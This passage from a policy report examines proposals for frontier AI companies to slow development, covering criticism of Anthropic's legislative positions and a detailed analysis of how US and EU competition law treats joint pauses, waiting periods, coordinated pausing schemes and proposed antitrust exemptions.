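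A more damaging criticism concerns what Anthropic has asked Congress for. In October it was promoting a draft bill that would have let officials ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of it causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, according to Tech Trenches. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said it was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it did none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Bullock predicting that the company will keep opposing strong laws.

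Amodei has since written that a federal law should set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas, and has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock proposed an easy test in which somebody writes the bill the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

### Whether slowing down is enough

Other critics think a speed limit is the wrong remedy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

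The figures in the table partly support Yoon. If AI halved the building time to 60 days, a 14-day wait would still allow 4.9 generations a year, compared with 3.0 today. A 90-day wait would limit the number to 2.4, but each might be a larger step. Yoon's criticism applies better to Anthropic's own rule than to the law Amodei wants, and he takes little account of the agency's power to lengthen the wait or block a model.

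Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that such a power would work. They argue that regulators don't know how to reliably determine what dangers a model may later pose, so companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to any rule based on thresholds, but it applies less to a fixed waiting period, which doesn't depend on anyone judging a model to be safe.

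Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer would show whether he objects mainly to a unilateral pause or to any pause.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of limiting the pace of AI development outweigh the downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. They also think it is unclear how much automated research will accelerate progress. They recommend preparing now by improving transparency and ways to verify agreements. If research automation later passed a danger threshold, they would favor incentives for companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI.

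### No joint limit so far

No group of frontier companies has announced a joint limit on the pace of development. Exame noted that Pachocki's essay did not announce an agreement, and the two essays of 30 November did not announce one either. Anthropic's 14-day wait and its delay to pretraining bind only Anthropic, which hopes to formalise such steps over time.

If the companies negotiate a limit, they will probably do so at the series of meetings they promised in the Accord. Altman believes discussing perplexity there could help. All six companies would have to agree on a measure, a figure and a way of checking it, and they have published none of these.

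A law would be hard to pass while President Trump opposes pacing. In September he dismissed the idea, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Freedom Bunker. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. After the November elections the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a bill with that much support might be too weak to be useful.

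Without a law, the companies would have to agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

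## Competition law and agreements between rivals to hold back

Competition (antitrust) law is the main legal obstacle to the coordination Amodei wants. In a footnote quoted in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he suggested that "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" could help.

Competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. If all the leading companies agree to the same delay, customers cannot avoid it by switching between them, and no company loses business to the others. That makes a joint delay attractive to companies that fear a race, but it also makes the companies look like a cartel.

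### The American and European rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. They judge agreements between competitors in two main ways.

- Some agreements are illegal per se, which means that a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output usually fall into this group.
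- Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to it, such as a better product.

The choice between the two approaches often decides the case. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), a joint pause would be illegal per se if a court treated it as an output restriction. Both approaches require an agreement, so a company that pauses on its own doesn't break section 1.

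Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue over an unlawful agreement, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If an unlawful joint delay cost customers $200 million, the companies could owe them $600 million. A company could therefore owe far more for keeping an unlawful agreement with its rivals than for ignoring its own safety framework, for which California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

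In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes a joint slowdown quite well. The article also has an exemption with four conditions:

- the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
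- consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
- the restrictions are indispensable to achieving it;
- the companies still face competition for a substantial part of the products.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking EU competition law, compared with 3 per cent for most breaches of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

### Engineers, carmakers and washing machines

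The leading American case on safety as a defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that an industry that considers itself unsuited to competition should ask Congress for an exemption.

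AI companies that want to slow down together would make much the same argument, that competition leads to careless work. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with them because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who haven't bought their products. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer, so the difference is partly one of scale.

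In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had been sharing patents and research on these controls since the 1950s. The government alleged that they had used this cooperation to delay introducing them, for instance by agreeing that no company would install a device before a set date. The defendants settled that year through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept, which banned such agreements without any admission of guilt.

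The case ended in a settlement, which is a weaker precedent than a judgment, but it is a useful warning about joint safety work. If AI companies agreed that none of them would introduce a better monitoring system until all were ready, they would be doing what the government accused the carmakers of doing. A pause would instead hold back the product until the safeguard was ready.

European regulators have punished similar behaviour more recently. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* describes how carmakers worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to make them cleaner than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

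The Commission was more sympathetic in its 1999 decision on CECED, the European association of appliance makers. Nearly all the producers of washing machines had agreed to stop making or importing their least efficient models. The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition, because it reduced choice and would raise some prices, but exempted it. It calculated that buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, and that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost. The manufacturers would also continue to compete on price and other features.

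The washing-machine agreement is the best precedent for a joint restriction with a public benefit, but AI companies would find it difficult to follow. They can't calculate the benefit of a delay if their estimates of the risk could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The washing-machine makers also gave up only their worst products, whereas a limit on capabilities would stop AI companies from building their best. Supporters of a limit could answer that a very capable model without adequate safeguards is the worst product for the public.

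### Four arrangements in rising order of risk

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & antitrust*, examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI developers and concluded that several could infringe Article 101. The table assesses four arrangements under American and European rules. These assessments are judgements, because no court is known to have ruled on such an arrangement between AI companies.

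| Arrangement | What customers may lose | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Very little | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Adopting a common safety standard | Some choice of products | Rule of reason, probably lawful if the standard is open and fair | Probably lawful, or a candidate for exemption |
| Agreeing a waiting period | Earlier access to better models | Serious risk of being illegal per se | Probably needs an exemption |
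| Agreeing not to train above a level | The most capable models, perhaps indefinitely | Highest risk of being illegal per se | Hardest to exempt |

Sharing test methods carries the least legal risk because each company still decides what to build and when to release it. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives joint research some protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying ventures, and it lets partners who notify the authorities limit damages to the actual loss. In the example above, they would owe $200 million instead of $600 million. Felstead (2025) says in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint work on red-teaming would probably qualify.

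Companies risk sharing more than the tests, because access to a rival's unreleased model could reveal what the rival will launch and roughly when. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only released ones. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may have been one reason.

A common safety standard carries more risk because it affects which products reach the market. Large companies could write one that only they can afford to meet. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes an antitrust expert who pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". A standard is easier to defend if newcomers can help write it and every company is free to exceed it. The European case against the carmakers concerned an agreement not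 to exceed the standard.

The Seoul stop clause is probably closest to this group. Because each signatory sets its own threshold, the companies haven't agreed on a common limit to output. A shared numerical threshold would have made the promise much stronger, but harder to defend in court.

A waiting period directly limits how soon companies can improve or sell their products. If several companies jointly adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait, their best defence would be that the delay was an ancillary restraint, meaning a necessary part of wider, lawful cooperation such as shared testing. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has argued that agreements to prevent catastrophic risks fall under the ancillary restraints doctrine and increase output overall.

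John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Clubic that the companies had put themselves in a difficult position by calling for a slowdown. They could have proposed joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence. The difference is substantive if the protocols require real work. A fourteen-day period in which every new model has to pass shared tests would be easier to justify than a pause of the same length with no required work.

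An agreement to give the government more time with new models raises the same problem. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* considers companies that want to offer more than the 30 days in the American review scheme but fear losing ground if they do so alone. They could avoid this by all agreeing to a longer period, but they would then be delaying jointly.

An agreement not to train above a certain level is riskier still, because it may have no end date and may not be part of a joint project. OpenAI's proposed limit based on perplexity would carry this risk if companies adopted it by private agreement. A limit that lasted only until companies could monitor their models would be easier to defend than a permanent one, but it would still restrict output.

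### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out the most detailed scheme for a joint pause. The scheme has five steps, according to Felstead's 2025 paper.

1. Developers or outside evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and holds back related research.
3. The other developers hear of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
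4. Researchers study the dangerous capability, and developers add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett propose four versions of the scheme, which Felstead assesses under American law.

| Version | Why companies pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, with no commitment | Low |
| Mutual auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor, who tells them when any model fails | Intermediate |
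| Pausing agreement | They have a contract with each other | High |
| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation obliges them | None from obeying it |

With a mutual auditor, rivals avoid contracting directly with each other, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Felstead thinks independent and objective tests would improve the companies' chances of having a court apply the rule of reason.

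He also points out that a pause needs firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, and that these are all evidence of an agreement between competitors. A plaintiff could therefore cite the monitoring against the companies in court, even though that monitoring is what makes holding back worthwhile in the earlier payoff table.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it. The promise to stop competing is probably lawful because it is unilateral. But the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance, which could turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output.

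### Requests for an exemption

Amodei wrote in September that the US government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express). By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

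Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. He was giving a personal opinion, but his agency is one of the two that enforce federal antitrust law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for building a cartel. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

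Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate bill to protect exchanges about AI risks earlier, in July. The bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would also let companies agree, under several conditions, to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI.

- The agreement must address a listed risk, such as help with biological weapons, loss of control over AI, or AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to such harms.
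- Reducing that risk must be its "exclusive purpose", with no more than an insubstantial part serving any other.
- The companies must send the Justice Department written notice before they start.
- If somebody sues, the companies have to prove that they qualify.

The bill could protect all four arrangements in the table, but perhaps not reliably. A company preparing to sell shares may struggle to prove that a delay shared with its rivals had no significant commercial purpose, and it would only learn whether it had succeeded after a lawsuit.

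Under the bill, companies wouldn't need the Justice Department's approval for an agreement, but the attorney general could ask a court to stop one, for example if it was likely to increase the overall risk. The department would have to keep the notices secret, so companies could agree on a limit without the public ever hearing about it, and outsiders then couldn't check whether they had kept it.

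It isn't confirmed that the annual defence bill includes the part on delays. In September, Kitson wrote in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026) that AI legislation was unlikely to pass before the end of the year.

### Lawful routes without an exemption

A statute requiring companies to wait or stop would be the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. They may also lobby for one together, since the Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act doesn't cover joint petitions to the government. Amodei's proposed legal waiting period would avoid the problem this way, but it would be difficult to get through Congress.

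Companies can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, has said any frontier company with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. But a letter doesn't stop states or private plaintiffs from suing, and Just Security notes that the process often takes months.

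General guidance would help more companies at once. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for views on new ones. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, they had not replaced the guidelines by July.

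Companies that follow a government-led standard are safest from antitrust liability if the government makes the standard compulsory, because official encouragement alone gives little protection. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court said that tacit approval by federal officials would not have made price-fixing lawful. If the Accord's signatories agreed on a waiting period at one of their meetings, the White House's sponsorship probably wouldn't protect them from a private lawsuit.

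The remaining option is for each company to hold back independently. The law generally allows a company to watch and respond to its rivals, so two companies could each slow down for as long as the other did without agreeing to do so. They could follow each other's progress through published figures, such as OpenAI's perplexity scores.

Even so, companies can face legal risk for what they say publicly. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for publicly offering to end a price war if its rival did the same, although the rival had not agreed. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. That statement seems unlikely to lead to a case, because it was part of a public debate about safety. But a detailed public offer to particular rivals would be riskier.

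### Whether companies overstate the obstacle

Several critics think companies are using competition law as an excuse. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, says legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also said the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver.

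Most of the experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance. They disagreed about how much existing law allows. Some thought the rule of reason could deal with legitimate cooperation, but one thought *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* might prevent courts from weighing safety against competition at all.

A Just Security article by advisers on the Schiff–Banks bill argues that legal uncertainty does real damage because company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at rival companies. It cites testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The testimony is good evidence of caution, but it doesn't show that such a discussion would have been illegal.

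The critics are probably right about sharing test methods and setting open standards, which companies have done for years without a known legal challenge. Their case is weaker for waiting periods and training limits. Kanter was referring to work on safety and security, and Lehane to discussions that seem not to have included an agreement to slow down. Both could be right even if a joint limit on pace is illegal.

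Companies could learn more about how competition law applies to a pacing agreement by submitting a draft to the Justice Department for review, but no frontier company is confirmed to have done so. A refusal would support Amodei's claim that companies need a waiver, while a favourable letter would make it harder for them to blame competition law for the lack of an agreement.
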